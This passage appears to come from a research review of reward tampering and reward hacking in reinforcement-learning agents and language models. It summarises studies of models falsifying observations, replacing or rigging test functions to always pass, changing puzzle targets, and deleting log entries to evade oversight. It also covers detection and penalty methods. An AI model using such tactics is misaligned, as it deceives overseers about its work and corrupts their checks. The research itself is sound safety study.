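On the small board, the best policy stops pressing once the cost exceeds 0.0114, which falls between the two costs where the agents' behaviour changed. Taken alone, this would be consistent with the agents stopping because tampering no longer increased their total reward. The real threshold may be somewhat higher, because the small board leaves out the need to explore.

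Incentives can't explain the failures at a penalty of 0.01 per press, because the best policy there presses once and then goes to the goal. The trained agents pressed about 27 times per episode, which lost them about 0.27 points, and most never learned the task.

Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep tampering at a penalty of 0.1 per press and that only about 3 of 20 runs would solve the task. The penalty may have worked so well because it also affects agents that haven't learned anything yet. An agent pressing at random for 640 steps would lose about 0.91 points at a penalty of 0.01, but about 9.1 at 0.1, which is far more than the goal is worth. At the higher penalty, PPO would have a strong signal against pressing long before it learned to reach the goal. Metoyer didn't test penalties between these two, which might have shown whether the change in behaviour depends on the point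 where tampering stops being the best policy or on how much a random agent loses.

Even with a penalty of 0.1, seven of the 20 agents pressed the reset at least once per episode, and all seven solved the task. Agents learned more slowly when a reset was available. The success rate averaged over training was 60% with a penalty of 0.1, 82% with a penalty of 1 and 90% with no reset.

### Other rewards that stall learning

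PPO can also fail when an added reward leaves the best policy essentially unchanged and involves no tampering. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained it in MiniGrid on boards with a wall that had a single gap. They used potential-based shaping to reward progress along the shortest path to the goal. When the agent could see only a 5-by-5 patch, 3 of 10 runs with the added reward never learned, while all 10 runs without it learned.

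Khabibullaev and Dandekar had a plausible explanation for the failed runs. In those runs, an agent that wandered until time ran out collected about 2.5 to 2.8 points without discounting, compared with about 2.1 for reaching the goal. The guarantee for potential-based shaping covers only the discounted return. The researchers shifted the potential so that the agent lost points by wandering, but 2 of 10 runs still never learned, and they did not settle why.

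The same study includes a bonus that rewards steps toward the goal and deducts nothing for steps away, so an agent can keep earning it by going in circles. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task. With discounting, moving back and forth between two cells can earn about 2 points, roughly as much as reaching the goal, so these agents may have been following their reward. An experimenter who looked only at success rates couldn't distinguish them from the three that failed under potential-based shaping.

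An earlier experiment with a television has the same ambiguity. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) rewarded agents for encountering things they couldn't predict. The experiment placed a TV in a maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. The TV drastically slowed learning, though with enough training some agents reached the maze's own reward consistently. The curiosity reward has no cap, so changing channels could have been the better policy under the combined curiosity and maze reward.

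Some agents trained with Metoyer's needs learned a poor policy even without the reset. In all nine failed DoorKey runs without it, the agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again. At a growth rate of 1/20, 9 of 10 agents did so. The other two needs grew in the meantime and lowered the return by more than the pick-ups raised it, although the habit looks like reward gaming because each pick-up was rewarded. The agents' mean discounted return was −0.94, while every layout had a solving route with a return of at least 0.97. No agent in KeyCorridor developed this habit.

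### How far to trust the study

The study is a single-author preprint that covers two small tasks and one learning algorithm. The differences between 20 of 20 and 0 of 20 are too large to be chance, but they could depend on PPO's settings. Metoyer kept the entropy coefficient, which sets how much the policy is rewarded for staying random, at 0.01 throughout. This is the obvious setting to vary for agents that ended up nearly random.

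From the third of five rounds onwards, Metoyer wrote down predictions before training and recorded a digital fingerprint of each file. Readers can confirm that the files match the fingerprints, but they have to take Metoyer's word for the dates. The results did not support 9 of 23 hypotheses, including a formula meant to predict when agents would keep picking up the key. Metoyer reports all nine, which makes selective reporting less of a worry. The prediction that tampering would displace the task held in both environments. In KeyCorridor, Metoyer had expected 6 of 20 runs with the reset to succeed, and none did.

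Metoyer checked the solving routes on the 200 layouts only after all the experiments had finished. This timing matters less than it would for a statistical test, because anyone can repeat the calculation, and a single solving route above 0.75 settles whether tampering was the best policy on that layout. Metoyer had also registered some of the small-board calculations in advance.

A more serious objection is that these calculations assume an agent that sees the whole board, while the trained agents saw only part of it, so the best policy might have been out of their reach. PPO could still have found a much better policy than the one it learned. At a growth rate of 1/160 with normalisation, the agents without a working reset had the same view and the same network, and they solved the task in every run while almost never choosing the seventh action. Their policies would have worked just as well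 with the reset switched on, for an undiscounted return of about 1.5 or more.

The program also had a bug that kept it from registering changes to doors during the first episode in each of the 16 parallel copies of the environment. The cap doesn't depend on this bug, and the bug is unlikely to explain the gap between the runs with and without the reset, since it affected both. Metoyer can't say how a corrected program would change the learning curves. Another team could find out with little computing, because the code is public and rounds two to five took about 13 hours on one desktop computer.

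## Running language models in the safety gridworlds

The agents trained in REALab and MiniGrid started with no knowledge of their environments and found the tamper action by chance. A language model can read a map and guess what a letter on it stands for, so it might find such an action without further training. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues into text and tested four language models on all nine, including the tomato garden, where the agent can falsify its own observations.

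### A map without a task

The prompt tells the model that it is the letter A on a grid and can move up, down, left or right. It shows the board as rows of characters, along with the last four observations and moves, but doesn't explain the other letters or state the agent's goal. The model writes out its reasoning and picks one move.

Two of the models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, come from OpenAI. The other two are versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B called Instruct, which answers fairly directly, and Thinking, which reasons at length first. Each model played 100 episodes in every world, spread over five random seeds. To reduce computation, Çağatan and Zhao stopped episodes after 50 steps, half the original limit. The tests were zero-shot, meaning the models had no training on these worlds.

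Çağatan and Zhao withheld the task for two reasons. The gridworlds have been public since 2017, so a model that recognised one might repeat the safe behaviour described in its training data. They also argue that designers often can't list everything that counts as safe, so a test shouldn't depend on such a list.

However, the prompts also leave out the reward. Çağatan and Zhao describe the observed reward as what the agent perceives, but in the zero-shot tests the model never receives this number. The deep reinforcement-learning agents of 2017 did learn from it. Leike and colleagues defended their hidden performance function by arguing that an agent should follow the spirit of its objective rather than the letter. These prompts state no objective, so a gap between the model's observed and true reward could simply mean that it guessed the wrong task.

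### How long the models stood in the bucket

In the tomato garden, three of the four models earned far more observed reward than true reward. The last column of this table is an estimate calculated from the two scores.

| Model | Observed reward | True reward | Steps in the bucket, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 | about 20 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 | about 15 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 | about 8 |
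| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 | 0 |

The estimate relies on the code that Leike and colleagues released, which gives 0.02 points per step for each cell that looks like a watered plant. The garden has 13 plants, so an agent that stays out of the bucket cell can receive at most 0.26 per step. When the agent is in the bucket cell, the bare ground also looks like watered plants, so it sees 28 of them and receives 0.56 per step.

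GPT-5-mini's observed reward exceeded its true reward by 9.85 points. Each step in the bucket adds at most 0.56 to this gap, so the model must have spent at least 17 steps there on average, or about 20 if the garden was as wet during those steps as in the rest of the episode. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's observed and true rewards were identical on every seed, so it apparently never entered the bucket.

Çağatan and Zhao inferred from the 2017 results that the maximum is about 55 for observed reward and 15 for true reward, but those results came from 100-step episodes. In 50 steps, an agent can earn at most 28 observed points or 13 true points. GPT-5-mini therefore earned nearly half of the possible observed reward, compared with about a quarter under the published estimate.

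None of the models did much watering. Eight plants are wet at the start, and in the released code each wet plant has a 5% chance of drying out at every step (the 2017 paper gives 3%). An agent that never watered a plant would still earn about 2.8 points of true reward in 50 steps. GPT-5-mini earned only 0.6 points more, and even Qwen3-235B-Instruct earned well under half the maximum.

Çağatan and Zhao write that the gaps for the two GPT models are "consistent with exploiting the observation channel". The models didn't end up in the bucket by moving at random. An agent moving at random would spend fewer than two of its 50 steps in any one of the board's 29 open cells, and GPT-5-mini spent about ten times as long in the bucket.

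But an agent exploiting the bucket for reward should have stayed in it. The bucket is at most eight moves from the start, and an agent can stay there by walking into the wall. This would earn more than 23 points, about 10 more than GPT-5-mini got. GPT-5-mini's 20 steps would fit a different routine, walking to the bucket and then repeatedly stepping out and back in. Its observed reward typically varied between episodes by the equivalent of only about two steps in the bucket, which suggests that it did much the same thing each time.

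A simpler explanation is that the models mistook the bucket for a destination. The bucket appears as the letter O in a niche at the edge of the garden, and a model that treats the board as a maze with an exit might well head there. The whole floor would then fill with the letter T, which the model might interpret as progress even without recognizing that T stands for a watered plant. The scores can't show whether this happened, and the episodes that Çağatan and Zhao print come from other gridworlds, so readers can't check what the models wrote on reaching the bucket.

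An experimenter could run a no-tampering baseline by leaving the bucket (O) on the board, making it do nothing, and counting how often the models stand on it. If GPT-5-mini still spent 20 steps there, the falsified observations would not explain its behaviour. A second version could show the model its observed reward after each move. If the model then stayed in the bucket, that would be much better evidence that it was tampering for reward.

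### A high safety score from a misread letter

In the off-switch world, a score can mislead when read without the model's reasoning. The tile marked I holds the agent in place half of the time. The performance function counts only episodes without an interruption, so an agent scores best by walking straight over the tile and ignoring the button that disables the tile.

Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a true reward of 41.27 and an observed reward of −1.64. These are close to the scores of an agent that always takes the direct route. Such an agent earns 42 when it gets through and −50 when it is stuck for all 50 steps, for an average of −4.

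Çağatan and Zhao read this model's reasoning and found that it took the I for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile on purpose, and after the interruption it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". Its scores are about as good as an agent can get, but they don't show that it accepts interruption. An agent that avoided items, or a different letter on the tile, might have produced the opposite score.

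The low scores in this world are also hard to interpret. GPT-4.1-mini had a true reward of −45.92, close to the −50 of an agent that never reaches the goal. Since the model mostly failed to reach the goal, its score is little evidence of whether it would resist interruption.

### Stating the goal in the boat race

Çağatan and Zhao used the boat race to test whether their models fail because nobody told them the task. The true reward in this environment rises by 1 for each clockwise step and falls by 1 for each anticlockwise step. In one extra condition, they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps.

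| Model | Told the goal? | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | no | −18.98 | −14.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | no | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | no | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | yes | 6.82 | 21.96 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | no | 24.07 | 48.42 |

Adding the goal to the prompt raised the Instruct model's true reward by 31 points, but it still did much worse than the Thinking model did without a stated goal. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the missing task description is not the main cause of the failures, because a capable model can infer the task from the board.

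The comparison supports a weaker conclusion, because the Thinking model may just be better at navigating. It also outperformed the Instruct model in several other worlds. Measuring how much the missing goal matters for a model requires testing that model with and without the goal. Çağatan and Zhao did this only for Instruct, and stating the goal made a large difference. They didn't state the goal in the tomato garden.

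The scores also cast doubt on whether Instruct was gaming the reward. Çağatan and Zhao call its behaviour without the goal "a clear exploit". In Leike and colleagues' code, an agent that steps back and forth over one arrow for 50 steps gets an observed reward of about 25, the same as from laps, and a true reward near 0. Instruct had an observed reward of −19.94 and a true reward of −9.06, so it entered few arrows correctly and drifted anticlockwise. Only Thinking, which did the task, came close to the maximum observed reward.

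GPT-5-mini is a better candidate. In one episode published by Çağatan and Zhao, it moves back and forth between two cells from step 36 on, mentioning the oscillation in its reasoning but continuing anyway. On average, though, it made about one and a half laps of progress per episode, and its observed reward was less than half of what a consistent exploit would have produced. Since it never saw a reward, it may have been stuck rather than gaming the reward. When Çağatan and Zhao let it reason for longer, its true reward rose from 12.66 to 21.2, values they describe as comparable.

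### Training smaller models on the reward

Reward does affect behaviour once a model trains on it. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. In their setup, the model makes four attempts from each starting position, and training makes the moves in the better-scoring attempts more likely.

The runs used four worlds: the absent supervisor, the boat race, island navigation and the lava world, which tests the agent on a changed map. They did not include the tomato garden. The agent can't alter its reward process in any of the four, so the runs are evidence about reward gaming and failures of learning, but not about tampering.

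In the boat race, the 7B and 14B models ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a true reward near 0, which matches the back-and-forth exploit. The untrained versions scored −24 and −35 on observed reward, so training produced the behaviour.

The absent-supervisor world gives a more interesting result. The shortcut crosses a penalty tile, which lowers the observed reward only in the supervised half of the episodes but always lowers the true reward. In the code of Leike and colleagues, the shortcut earns 47 points without the penalty and 17 with it, while the long route earns 41. The average scores therefore depend on the agent's policy as follows:

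| Policy | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the long route | 41 | 41 |
| Always take the shortcut | 32 | 17 |
| Take the shortcut only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 |

In the zero-shot tests, GPT-5-mini scored 28.09 and 13.39, similar to the scores of an agent that always takes the shortcut. Çağatan and Zhao confirm that all four models preferred the shorter path whether or not the supervisor was present, so they weren't taking advantage of the supervisor's absence. The models had no way of knowing that the tile carried a penalty, and the shortcut is a sensible choice for anyone who assumes the aim is to reach the goal.

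After training, two of the three 7B runs had an observed reward of about 25 and a true reward of about 10, which is still consistent with always taking the shortcut. The 14B model reached about 40 and 25. An agent that always took the shortcut would average an observed reward of only 32, so this model must have taken the long route in most of the supervised episodes. Çağatan and Zhao interpret the results as the same failure at every size, but the 14B model seems to have learned to behave differently when unsupervised, which is the strategy the world was designed to detect. However, they ran out of budget before its training had converged.

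Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to too little exploration. They argue that a language model is competent enough to find a rewarding strategy at once and then never tries the safe one. They tested several remedies, including a prompt that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves, credit for individual steps and a bonus for varied output. None stopped the models from settling on the unsafe strategy in the absent-supervisor world.

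Better exploration could teach a model to take the long route when the supervisor is watching, because this raises its observed reward from 17 to 41. It would give the model no reason to take that route when the supervisor is away, because the shortcut then earns 6 points more. In the boat race, a model that discovered laps would earn the same observed reward as before. These models were close to the best policy for their observed reward, whereas Metoyer's agents earned less than half of what they could have.

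Island navigation shows a real failure of learning. The agent loses a point per step and should walk to a goal without falling into the water. Falling in ends the episode. The smaller models learned to head for the water, because ending the episode quickly loses fewer points than wandering until time runs out. Reaching the goal would have earned them about 45 points. One of the three 14B runs found the goal.

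### Safety rules from one-bit warnings

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gave language models more information about the same gridworlds. The prompts describe the board, how movement works and what earns visible reward, but don't mention safety. In the boat race, for example, the prompt states the reward for an arrow tile and tells the model to maximise its reward over 20 steps.

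The two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, write a complete plan of moves for each episode. After three episodes, the model receives its rewards and a warning for each dangerous step. Each warning is a single bit, so it doesn't indicate what was wrong or how serious it was. The model then writes rules for itself, which are added to the prompt for the next round. The process runs for three rounds, and the model's weights stay fixed.

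Gallego used five worlds: the off switch, the absent supervisor, the boat race, whisky and gold, and a puzzle in which the agent can push a box irreversibly into a corner. Like Çağatan and Zhao's training runs, the study leaves out the tomato garden, so it has no direct evidence about tampering. Gallego found that warnings were useless to models with minimal prompts, because those models couldn't come up with another route. The resulting advice for prompts is to specify the task clearly but not the safety objective.

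With the fuller prompts, Claude learned from the warnings and reached a median of zero warnings in all five worlds. Gemini did so in four. In the off-switch world, Claude first took a detour over the button that disables the interruption. After the warnings, it wrote that cell B was a dangerous hazard and cell I was safe, and took the direct route. Gallego presents such rules as correct reasoning about the hidden concern, but this rule doesn't mention what the button does, so it might not carry over to an off switch that looked different. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a similar score by mistaking the interruption for an item.

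Gallego also claims that reflecting on reward alone makes models hack it. In the boat race without warnings, Claude started with perfect laps, earning a visible reward of 10 and a true reward of 20. Two rounds later, it earned −5 and −10. The model had reasoned its way to a policy that was worse by both measures, which is not reward hacking. The comparison is also flawed because the prompt in this condition reported "No safety warnings" after every episode, including the dangerous ones, so the models received false reassurance as well as less information.

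One of the study's text scenarios is a clearer case of gaming. A model handles ten support tickets and earns 1 visible point for resolving a ticket or 3 for closing it unresolved, which lowers the true reward by 1. With a fixed prompt and no warnings, both models closed all ten tickets, earning 30 visible points and a true reward of −10. With warnings, both learned to resolve them.

The same method could be tried in the tomato garden. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved that an agent can't identify a corrupted reward from the observed reward alone. A warning based on the true reward would give the agent the outside evidence it needs, but only if the agent couldn't interfere with the warnings. Gallego tested false alarms and found that true reward fell by an average of only 15% when half of the safe steps triggered one. An agent that tampered with its warnings would presumably suppress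 real ones instead. Gallego didn't test missed warnings but suspects they do more harm than false ones.

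## Training language models that can edit the code that scores them

The models that Çağatan and Zhao trained could not alter their reward in any of the four training worlds. A coding task makes it easy to give a model that ability. The model writes a program, a test file runs it and returns a score, and the model can edit both the program and the test file.

Suppose the task is to write a function that doubles a number, and the tests check that it returns 4 for 2 and 10 for 5. If a model rewrites the test file so that it always reports success, it has changed the reward function, which is reward-function tampering. If the model instead writes a function that returns 4 for 2, 10 for 5 and 0 for everything else, this is reward gaming, because the tests are unchanged but a useless program passes them. Adding more tests would expose the second trick, but would not stop a model that can replace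 them. Papers about coding models usually call both "reward hacking", so a single hacking rate can include both.

### An arithmetic puzzle with an editable test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle in which the model must reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing a few given numbers, using each exactly once. For example, given 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, the model could answer 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10.

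The model sees two short Python files. The solution file contains the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the answer. The test file has a function that checks whether the answer uses the right numbers and equals the target. The model returns both files. The observed reward is 1 if the returned test passes and 0 if it doesn't, plus a basic reward for correct formatting.

The researchers determine the true reward by checking the answer against the original numbers and target. This check is exact, takes little compute, and plays no part in training. They count an attempt as hacking when the returned test passes but the answer is wrong. Since the original test accepts only correct answers, such an attempt must have changed one of the files. An attempt that edits the test and also solves the puzzle doesn't count, so the reported rates cover only tampering done instead of solving the puzzle.

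The model can cheat by making the checking function always return True, which is reward-function tampering. It can also replace the target in the solution file with a number it can reach. This looks more like input tampering, since the checking function stays the same but reads a false target. If the target counts as a setting of the reward function, this is also reward-function tampering.

The standard prompt asks for edited versions of both files and says the model will be rewarded only if the test passes. The rules of the puzzle make the intended task fairly clear, but the prompt doesn't forbid changes to the test, so a model that edits the test isn't breaking an explicit instruction.

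### Which models learned to tamper

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models directly with GRPO, the method that compares several attempts at the same problem. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and came from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six got better at the puzzles instead.

These six models did not find the best policy for their observed reward. Editing the test earns full reward every time, while an honest attempt earns it only if the model finds an answer. The models probably tried editing the files too rarely for GRPO to reinforce it. Metoyer's agents made the opposite mistake, pressing a reset button when doing the task would have earned more reward.

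The researchers then added an earlier training stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. OpenAI's o4-mini supplied about 16,000 worked solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the returned test. Developers often filter data this way. o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and about 1.2% of the kept examples, or roughly 190, contained this cheating.

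| Model | GRPO alone | Imitation of o4-mini, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | did not learn to hack | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | did not learn to hack | 80–90% at its peak |
| Qwen3-4B | did not learn to hack | under 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | did not learn to hack | under 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | did not learn to hack | near zero |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 60.7% | see below |

Hacking rates were near zero after imitation alone, but rose during the reinforcement learning that followed, when tampering began to earn reward. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, true reward fell as hacking increased, so the models stopped solving puzzles they could solve before.

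The best evidence that the cheating examples caused this comes from another run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that left out those examples but was otherwise the same. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. The paper doesn't report how many training runs each rate is based on, but a difference of more than 90 percentage points is unlikely to be chance.

They also varied the share of cheating examples in a smaller set of 2,000. With 5% cheating examples (100 in all), Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked in about 80% of attempts. The same model had stayed below 20% after training on the larger set, which had nearly twice as many cheating examples but about eight times as many honest ones. The share of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number, perhaps because honest examples make the model better at solving the puzzles.

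Results for Qwen2.5-3B fit this explanation. With GRPO alone, the model hacked in about 60% of attempts. After imitating the set with 5% cheating examples, it levelled off at about 19%, and with 10% or 20% cheating examples it reached roughly 45–52%. Imitating mostly good data can therefore leave a model tampering less than GRPO alone, even when the data includes a few cheating examples.

### The two models cheated in different ways

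Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained to imitate o4-mini, edited the test file in essentially every hacked attempt. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with GRPO alone, never edited the test file. It changed the target in all of its hacked attempts and also changed the given numbers in about 7% of them.

On the puzzle with target 57, the smaller model tried several sums, found that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 equals 175, and changed the target to 175. The larger model wrote that an exhaustive search had found no valid solution, although one exists, and replaced the checking function with one that always returns True. It may have learned to make this claim along with the edit, because o4-mini tended to cheat after failing to find an answer.

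Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the cheating examples taught both a willingness to cheat and a particular way to do it. This seems plausible, but the two models being compared differ in size and training. A cleaner experiment would train the same starting model in two separate runs, one with examples of edited tests and the other with examples of changed targets.

### Prompts that name or forbid the loophole

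In one experiment, the researchers added a note to every training prompt to tell the model that the environment had a loophole: the test would pass if the model made the checking function always return True. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to make the model connect the bad behaviour with the unusual prompt and behave normally without it.

With the note in place, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked in nearly 100% of attempts. When the researchers removed the note after training, hacking almost disappeared in both models. Khalifa and colleagues take this to mean that the hacking depended on the prompt and that the models had not deeply internalised it.

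An experimenter who tested these models only with the ordinary prompt would therefore see almost no tampering, even though adding one note to the prompt makes them tamper nearly every time. The experiment doesn't show how closely a prompt must resemble the note to cause tampering. A comment in a real codebase saying that someone can override a check might be enough.

The note also doesn't say that using the loophole is acceptable. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) presents five versions of a training prompt that differ on this point. One asks the model to reward hack at every opportunity, a neutral one just describes the exploits, and another warns that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them. The note in Countdown-Code is closest to the neutral version, so its effect may come simply from the difference between the training and test prompts.

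Khalifa and colleagues also tried forbidding changes to the test. Two such prompts reduced hacking in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to below 20%, but the model stopped solving puzzles altogether with the stricter one. With the milder one, its success rate settled near 40%, about half the rate it reached without the cheating examples.

Penalties worked better. Subtracting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for a hacked attempt brought hacking below 20% while the true reward kept improving. Even with the largest penalty, a successful hack earned 0.25, compared with 0 for an honest failure. A model that maximised its reward would therefore still tamper whenever it had less than a 25% chance of solving the puzzle honestly, or less than a 75% chance with the smallest penalty.

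A designer can apply the penalty without knowing the right answer, because comparing the returned files with the originals shows the changes. This is much easier than detecting manipulation of a human supervisor.

### Programming problems with a replaceable test function

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave models a harder task and tracked how tampering developed during training. The task used medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a website where people practise for coding interviews. The model saw a description of the problem and the first line of the function it had to write. It could not see the tests, but it could replace run_tests, the function that ran them. Wu and Tang never prompted the models to replace it.

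Code that compiles earns 0.5 points, and passing all the tests earns another 3. Replacing the tests with something that always passes therefore earns the full 3.5 points. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, trained without write access, solved 15.2% of the test problems. At that rate, honest work would earn an average of at most about 1 point per attempt, so the incentive to tamper was large.

Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B both trained for 200 steps, with 256 attempts per step. Wu and Tang saw the same three phases in all five runs of each model:

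- In roughly the first 10 steps, many attempts replaced the test function, but the new tests contained checks that the model's own program failed.
- Until about step 25, the models mostly left the test function alone and tried to solve the problems, usually without success.
- After that, they replaced the test function again, now with print statements that cannot fail, and this soon became their main strategy.

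The first phase, which Wu and Tang call "failed hacking", may not have been an attempt to cheat. Language models have learned from a great deal of code in which programmers wrote a few tests for their own work, so the models may have written tests out of habit. A model that tries to cheat has little reason to write a test that its program can fail. If the early rewrites were a habit, the incentive to tamper shows only in the third phase, when the models settled on tests that check nothing.

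The researchers suggest that the models return to tampering because honest reward is scarce, and they tested this in two ways. First, they switched to easy and medium problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving these honestly and never reached the third phase, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still reached it. Second, they limited how many correct attempts could influence each training step, using limits from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to tampering.

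Tampering still got at least as much reward as honest work on the easier problems, so a better-designed reward doesn't explain Phi-4-mini's honesty there. The explanation may be that GRPO scores each attempt by how far its reward lies above the average of its group of 16, relative to the spread within the group. If every attempt compiles, one tampers successfully and none of the others solves the problem, the tampering attempt scores about 3.9. If 12 of the others solve it, the tampering attempt scores only about 0.5, so training reinforces tampering much less. A model that solves most problems may therefore never learn to tamper, even though it could get more reward by doing so.

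*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* describes a similar coding environment, in which Qwen3-4B hacks by overwriting the tests. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had much less success getting models to hack in *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

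EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models don't easily generalize hacking from one coding problem to another. But in Wu and Tang's setting, where the same exploit worked on every problem, Qwen3-8B ended up tampering in 75.2% of attempts. The difference may have more to do with how easily a model can discover and repeat an exploit than with its inclination to cheat.

The EleutherAI experiment also shows how a measurement can overstate hacking. The researchers scored each program with a weak test and a secure one and treated a gap between the scores as a sign of hacking. Many of the apparent hacks were honest programs with bugs that had passed weak tests covering too few cases.

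### A penalty based on the model's internal state

Wu and Tang's remedy is to look for signs of tampering in the model's internal activations. They wrote 80 pairs of similar sentences, one describing taking an illegitimate shortcut and the other describing doing the job properly. They averaged the difference in activations between the two sentences across 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction, and used the other 20 to check it. An attempt gets a high shortcut score if the model's activations lie far along this direction.

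The score rose during training as tampering became more common. It separated tampering from non-tampering attempts with a value of 97, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Control directions for features such as formality and verbosity reached only 51 to 57. Similar directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated followed tampering less closely.

During training, the researchers lowered the reward for any attempt whose shortcut score was above the average for attempts at the same problem. They write that the score comes from the last token of the prompt, but that would give every attempt at a problem the same score, so they presumably measured it on the attempts themselves.

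The table gives results for the more effective of two versions, which multiplies the reward by a factor. It also includes a penalty from another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, which judged whether an attempt appeared to exploit the evaluator. Each cell gives the tampering rate with write access, then the share of LeetCode problems solved without it.

| Model | Trained without write access | Write access, no remedy | Penalty from a judge | Penalty from shortcut score |
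|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 2.5% / 15.2% | 99.9% / 1.2% | 31.6% / 8.1% | 24.9% / 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.9% / 6.8% | 78.9% / 1.9% | 23.6% / 4.3% | 15.1% / 5.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 79.0% / 11.5% | – | 18.1% / 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 75.2% / 14.0% | – | 16.0% / 24.5% |

The shortcut penalty greatly reduced tampering and restored much of the models' ability to solve problems. But Phi-4-mini still tampered about ten times as often as the baseline version, which was trained without write access. The judge came fairly close to matching the shortcut penalty, even though its prompt didn't mention rewritten tests.

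At the strength Wu and Tang chose, the penalty they describe as a discount turns a reward into a loss. An attempt with a shortcut score one standard deviation above the average would drop from 3.5 points to about −1.6. At half that strength, it would keep about 0.9 points, more than the 0.5 for an honest program that compiles but fails the tests. This may explain why Phi-4-mini tampered in 84.0% of attempts at the lower strength and 24.9% at the higher one.

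The penalty applies only to attempts that score above their group's average. So if a model tampers in all 16 attempts at a problem, those with below-average scores still earn the full 3.5 points. Some of the remaining tampering may come from such groups.

The researchers acknowledge that denying a model access to its tests is generally simpler than intervening in its internal state. They chose the setting because it makes tampering easy to observe, and they don't claim that real coding systems are usually set up this way.

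### Whether milder hacking leads to tampering

In Countdown-Code and in Wu and Tang's experiments, the models trained in the same setting where they could tamper with their reward. Another worry is that a model might learn a milder form of hacking and then tamper with its reward at the first opportunity. Researchers can test this by training in stages, first rewarding the milder behaviour and then giving the model a chance to tamper.

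*Satisfied, Not Solving* cites a finding by Denison and colleagues (2024) that language models trained on gameable environments could generalise to tampering with their own reward. This description is based on that citation, not the study's text, and does not include the study's rates.

*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises to high-harm reward hacking* (2025) describes a related experiment with 8,993 model-generated tasks, which differ in how much harm a hack would cause and in whether the model has to evade oversight. In one task, a drone earns a point for every hot spot it finds after a warehouse fire. It can create more hot spots by lighting fires with a welding torch. A scan of the flight log would normally detect this and deduct 100 points, but the drone can delete the incriminating entries. Lighting the fires exploits a poor reward rule, while deleting the entries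 is input tampering because it falsifies the data the scan reads.

The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on about 750 examples in which hacking caused only minor harm and there was no oversight. They then tested it on hackable tasks with serious harm and oversight to evade. The rate of successful hacking rose from 23% to 50%. When half of the training tasks also included oversight, it rose from 28% to 78%. Both starting rates come from the same model on the same kind of task, so differences of about five points may be noise, but both increases are much larger. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini showed very little increase when its training tasks had no oversight.

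This is some evidence that milder hacking can lead to tampering, but the 50% figure covers more than tampering. Some tasks require the model to falsify evidence or interfere with the oversight directly, while others only require it to choose a hack that weak oversight can't detect. The prompts also explained exactly how the reward worked, so the model didn't have to discover that it could tamper. Since the model learned by imitating examples, the experiment doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

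EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then tested whether they would use 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, and Qwen3 32B both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. EleutherAI's full collection includes both gaming and tampering. In one tampering problem, the submitted program can alter the inputs from which the test calculates the correct answers. Because the overall rates combine the two categories, they don't show how much of the transfer was from gaming to tampering.

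Reward hacking can also spread to quite different tasks without tampering. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it to be sycophantic raised its rate of gaming coding tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%.

Khalifa and colleagues tested the reverse direction, whether learning to tamper leads to gaming. They trained models on the number puzzle, then gave the models ordinary coding problems from HumanEval and a LeetCode dataset, with up to three tests visible and the others hidden. They used a second language model to look for programs that copied the expected answers or returned fixed values to pass the visible tests. Its judgements agreed moderately to substantially with human judgements.

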